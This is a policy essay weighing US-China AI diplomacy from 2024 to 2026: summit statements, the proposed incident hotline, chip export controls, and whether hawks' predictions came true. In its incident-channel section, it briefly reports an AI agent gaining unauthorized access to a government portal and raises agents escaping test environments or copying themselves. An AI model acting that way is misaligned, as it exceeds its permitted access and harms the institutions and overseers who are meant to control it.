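Beijing could refuse to discuss safety with a government that is trying to cripple its AI industry. The events of November 2026 are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that Beijing will put up with some new restrictions. The rule on data centers took effect on November 19, according to a guide by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and were conspicuously friendly, as Ng describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They also reached their agreement on military AI there.

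Beijing might not tolerate maximum pressure. The November rule left the H200 on sale and didn't restrict chipmaking equipment. A ban on servicing the machines that Chinese factories already own, for example, would hurt much more. Beijing can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, Washington suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended the new controls. McGuire's essay doesn't explain how Washington would respond if China did this again.

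Talks could also weaken the pressure. When Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and Trump expects to see Xi again in December. McGuire's plan requires the administration to tighten controls while it prepares for summits, but the administration has sometimes delayed controls.

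## The official US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

Hawks made most of their predictions about AI talks with Beijing when hardly any had taken place. The two governments have now held two official sessions, in Geneva in May 2024 and New York in September 2026. They have also issued a joint statement on nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three summits. The governments have published little about any of this, but enough to check some of the predictions.

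### Geneva, May 2024

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official dialogue to the November 2023 summit in California, where Biden and Xi agreed to start it. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

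According to McGuire, American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who mostly complained about export controls. McGuire worked in the office that Chhabra ran, so he was well placed to know what happened. He had also helped design the export controls.

The two governments' statements afterward partly support him. China said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, so each side arrived with a complaint the other didn't intend to address. But they also compared their approaches to AI risk, and both called the exchange constructive.

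The Chinese statement doesn't fully fit McGuire's description of the delegations, though. It lists participants from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the cyberspace regulator as well as the foreign ministry. Those agencies write most of China's AI rules, so some of the Chinese participants presumably knew a good deal about regulating AI, even if they couldn't have discussed how to test a model for knowledge of pathogens. Chhabra and Center were policy officials too. The delegations may have differed mostly in their instructions. If so, sending more engineers would have helped little unless Beijing also allowed them to talk.

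The Brookings commentary says the Geneva meeting stalled and recommends that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts. That seems right whichever explanation is correct, because engineers can't commit a government and diplomats may not understand the commitments they are asked to make.

### The nuclear statement and a gap of two years

On November 16, 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

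The Lima statement's wording on nuclear weapons covers the decision to use them, but not the sensors and software that leaders use to detect an attack. If an AI system wrongly reported five incoming missiles and a frightened president ordered a launch, the statement's requirement of human control would still be met. Petrov was further down the chain of command, and the statement would not stop either government from replacing someone like him with a machine.

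McGuire doesn't think the Lima statement can serve as a template, because he regards nuclear launch as the only military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. The statement is consistent with his view, since neither government had to stop doing anything it was known to be doing. It is evidence that Beijing will eventually agree to promises that suit it, but hardly any evidence about whether Beijing would agree to promises that don't.

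Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, and the two governments said they would hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but they never did. Biden left office in January 2025, and 28 months passed between the session in Geneva and the one in New York.

Neither government has fully explained the delay, but there are several likely reasons. The Geneva talks had produced no project for officials to continue. Biden's team ran out of time, and in 2025 the two governments dealt with each other mostly over the trade war. The new administration also tended to treat AI safety as an excuse for regulation, as Vance did in Paris.

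American officials seem to have become more interested in talks as the models improved. By May 2026, as Singer notes, frontier models had found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. This gave the Treasury its own reason to worry about what Chinese models would soon be able to do. It may also help explain why Bessent, rather than a diplomat or a scientist, came to lead the talks.

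### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in mid-May. On May 19 Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* said the White House had not formally announced the talks, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan.

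A hawk could take this as a sign that Beijing wanted the talks more than Washington did, and may be right. But Trump also had a domestic reason not to advertise them, because he had been arguing that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington and cover both the risks of frontier models and the tensions from competing over them. By early September, two people briefed on the plans were describing a narrower agenda focused on AI safety risks, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). These would be the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office.

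On Sunday, September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York for economic and trade consultations. AI seems to have been only one of the topics. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese report, which mentions AI only in its last sentence, despite the headline. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

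One clear advantage of moving AI into the trade talks was that He Lifeng, who is far more senior than Yang Tao, could settle things that Yang would have had to refer to Beijing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the weekend to press for an incident channel. The two presidents approved one within a week, a more concrete result than any from the Geneva talks.

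The disadvantage is that the same three people were discussing AI safety and bargaining over tariffs. That makes it hard to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks, as the Brookings commentary recommended. Bessent leads both the trade talks and the AI talks, and his department helped write the chip restrictions that Washington announced in November.

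### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi arrived in Washington on September 23, during an American debate about AI. The researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and other companies of "gambling with our lives." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei had then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

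On the morning of September 24, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)," his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He said China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that he did not expect the summit to produce any guardrails.

Xi sounded different in public. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged at the White House that AI stay under human control. He also suggested that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly guard against the misuse of AI. Trump was probably right in a narrower sense, since neither leader wanted to slow AI down and Chinese officials had been about as scornful of Amodei's essay as Trump was.

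The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday, September 25, and Beijing published its own the next day. The passages on AI are only a few sentences long and don't quite match.

| Subject | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence," which both sides agreed to use | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
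| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House reported that the two governments had agreed on what to call the technology, but the Chinese text does not reflect that agreement. The White House evidently means all AI, but confusion could arise if a Chinese official decided that a rogue agent wasn't intelligent enough to report. Given this discrepancy, the two governments may also have trouble agreeing on what counts as an incident.

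Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that both governments consider New York the first. So the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met at least once, if a session held as part of a trade negotiation counts.

Beijing gave the agreement little prominence. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The first item is a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability," and the White House used nearly the same phrase. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which may matter as much as the AI agreement in a crisis involving military AI.

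### An incident channel with few details

The AI channel is so far less clearly defined than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some people have compared it. Washington and Moscow's June 1963 hotline agreement had an annex that gave the cable's route, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the number of teleprinters each side would supply. Each government's text on the AI channel is one sentence long, and neither text names the agency that will answer. Berkowitz points out that it also isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would tell the other.

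An incident in June shows why the threshold for notifying the other country matters. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. China was not affected, but the same agent might have tried a Chinese website next. Under a rule that covered only damage in the other country, Washington would not have had to warn Beijing. But requiring notice of every escape from a test environment might produce so many messages that people stopped reading them.

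A warning also has to get through several steps:

1. A company notices that its model has done something dangerous.
2. The company tells its government.
3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They contact the right agency in the other country, which answers.
5. That agency believes them and can act on what it hears.

The second step is not automatic even in the United States. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is a very long time if an agent is copying itself, and the reports go to a state emergency office rather than to the federal government. A company could call the White House sooner, but it might prefer to understand its own mistake first.

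Beijing has failed at the fourth step before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The hawks are right that an AI channel could fail in the same way. But the public incidents of 2026 mostly involved American models, so Washington may well be the first to have to decide whether to make an embarrassing call.

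### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries, that Washington had begun "important work" by setting up the dialogue. He said it would protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also said the two countries were establishing the warning channel. That suggests they were still setting it up more than six weeks after announcing it.

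It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised for November. Neither government's September text gave a date or place for it. Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and the two governments could call that the November exchange. But a conversation of about an hour between presidents, which also had to cover farm exports, Iran and oil shipments, would be a poor substitute for a meeting of experts.

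The Shenzhen meeting produced statements about AI from both leaders. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its security risks. Favoring guardrails is compatible with opposing global regulation, but it is hard to tell whether Trump and Xi agreed on anything until someone specifies the guardrails.

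The second statement, on military AI, has more content. Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip when he spoke to CNBC on November 20. But he described it in three ways, as AsiaOne quotes him:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

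These versions would permit different things. For decades American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version seems to forbid the gun. The second probably would not, since shooting down a missile isn't usually a major action. Under the third, an admiral could order an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose all the targets, since a human had launched the operation.

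The third version would be the easiest for either military to accept. The Pentagon has required since 2012 that autonomous weapons allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so Washington would give up little. China would also give up little, especially if it kept its narrow definition of an autonomous weapon.

McGuire could therefore say that Shenzhen doesn't refute his view that nuclear launch is a special case. The two governments extended the promise from nuclear weapons to major military operations, but apparently by making it too loose to restrict anyone. If they later published a definition that ruled out a system one of them wanted, he would find that harder to reconcile with his view.

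### Reactions

CBS News reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that some analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. An official Chinese response on September 28 was warmer, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

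Conservatives are divided over the talks, with Chang against them and Salvador for them. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) warned Trump not to use decisions about Taiwan, including arms sales, as leverage in any negotiation. McGuire and Singer make a similar argument about chips. All three fear that a president who wants a friendly summit will concede something that was not supposed to be negotiable.

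A dialogue that Trump started is probably harder for Republicans to attack than one that Biden started. Trump also faces a new Congress, which Democrats won control of in the November midterm elections. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is in line to chair it. He led a September letter on the AI talks with fellow Democrats Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. As chair, he could call officials to hearings and ask them who answers the incident channel.

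After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) worried that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington could strain the larger relationship. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was a simpler subject than AI or chips, and that the two sides might want to begin with something easy to build trust. But farm trade and AI are different enough that success with one may not help much with the other.

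### Did Beijing win chips?

Chang predicted that Beijing would want something in return for an AI agreement, most likely easier access to advanced chips. Beijing did raise the subject in Geneva, but it doesn't seem to have gained anything by doing so. On December 2, 2024, sixteen days after the Lima statement, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs. None of the eight outcomes on Beijing's list from September 2026 is about chips. In November, the Trump administration tightened the rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

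China has obtained American chips, but Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 in December 2025, five months before he and Xi agreed to talk about AI, so it is very unlikely that he did so in exchange for the talks. Beijing can also bargain more effectively with rare earth controls, as it did in late 2025. An offer to discuss AI safety gives it much less leverage over an administration that is skeptical of AI safety.

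The published record could omit some concessions. If officials postponed a chip rule because a summit was coming, nobody would list the delay among the outcomes. Lutnick's slowness over Megaspeed may be an example, but Trump described the motive as protecting the whole relationship rather than the AI dialogue, so ending the dialogue would not have removed that motive. Chang's prediction has failed as far as the public record shows.

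### Did Beijing send people who understand AI?

McGuire complained that the Chinese sent the wrong people to Geneva. He Lifeng, an economic official, led the Chinese side in New York. Neither government has published a list of the other attendees, so technical staff may have been present. But Bessent and Greer, the Americans named in the official reports, aren't technical experts either.

This result is slightly awkward for the hawks. The delegations seem to differ less than they did in Geneva, but perhaps because Washington's has become more like Beijing's. A hawk who expects talks to teach China about American safety methods can take some comfort that trade negotiators have few to reveal, but that should worry anyone who hopes the talks will make AI safer. The next session will be a better test, because the leaders have already agreed to have a channel, and only people with some technical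 knowledge can decide what it is for.

### Did Washington accept limits?

Chang feared that the United States would give up military advantages. It has promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, which was already American policy. It has also promised that humans will take part in major military decisions, which was already policy too if the promise is read as loosely as possible. It has not accepted any limit on training or releasing AI models. Trump says he won't allow strong regulation of AI, and Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

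The fear could still come true if a later administration interpreted the Shenzhen promise strictly and Beijing did not. Chang might say that this is how democracies lose out in arms control agreements. But a later administration could restrain itself without any agreement, and it could also drop a promise that exists mainly in a television interview.

McGuire's view has held up somewhat better than Chang's. He expected that talks would not persuade Beijing to restrain its AI development while it believed it could catch up, and they haven't. His explanation is harder to confirm, because Washington hasn't seriously offered to restrain its own development, and two countries that both want to go faster will not agree to slow down, whichever is ahead.

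### Is any of it verifiable?

Outsiders can't check the promises about human control. De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect Beijing to sign AI agreements and then break them, but no one has shown whether it is keeping or breaking the Lima and Shenzhen promises. Their prediction remains untested, and it may be untestable for promises this vague, since a government can hardly violate "minimum guardrails" that nobody has defined.

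The dialogue and the channel are easier to check, at least partly, because it is clear whether officials have met. On the Cold War hotline, operators sent each other a test message every hour so that each government knew the other was still listening. The AI channel could do the same with very little effort. The tests would show whether Beijing answers, which is one of the things hawks doubt, but not whether it reports its own accidents.

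It will take much longer to judge Beijing's candor. Suppose that a completely honest Chinese government would have something to report once a year on average, with incidents occurring at random. The chance that it would report nothing for *t* years is then

e^−*t*.

If China averages one serious incident a year, which is a guess, the chance of none in six months is about 61 percent, so Washington would learn almost nothing if Beijing stayed silent until next summer. The chance of none in three years is about 5 percent, so silence for that long would be fairly strong evidence that Beijing was hiding something. If serious incidents become more common, as they may, Washington will have its answer sooner. American intelligence agencies might also learn of a Chinese accident that Beijing had not mentioned, which would settle the question at once.

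### Before Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time this year. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce after January 10. Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view."

The Miami summit will test Chang's prediction about chips more severely than the earlier summits did. Beijing has a new grievance in the November rule, a deadline that gives it leverage, and an AI dialogue it could offer to continue. If Washington suspends the rule in exchange for rare earths or soybeans, that would be a familiar trade concession that had little to do with the AI talks. If it suspends the rule and the two governments announce a new round of AI talks in the same text, Chang will have a good case that he was right. If the rule survives and the officials running the dialogue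 name a contact point for the channel, it will be much harder to argue that Beijing only wanted the chips.
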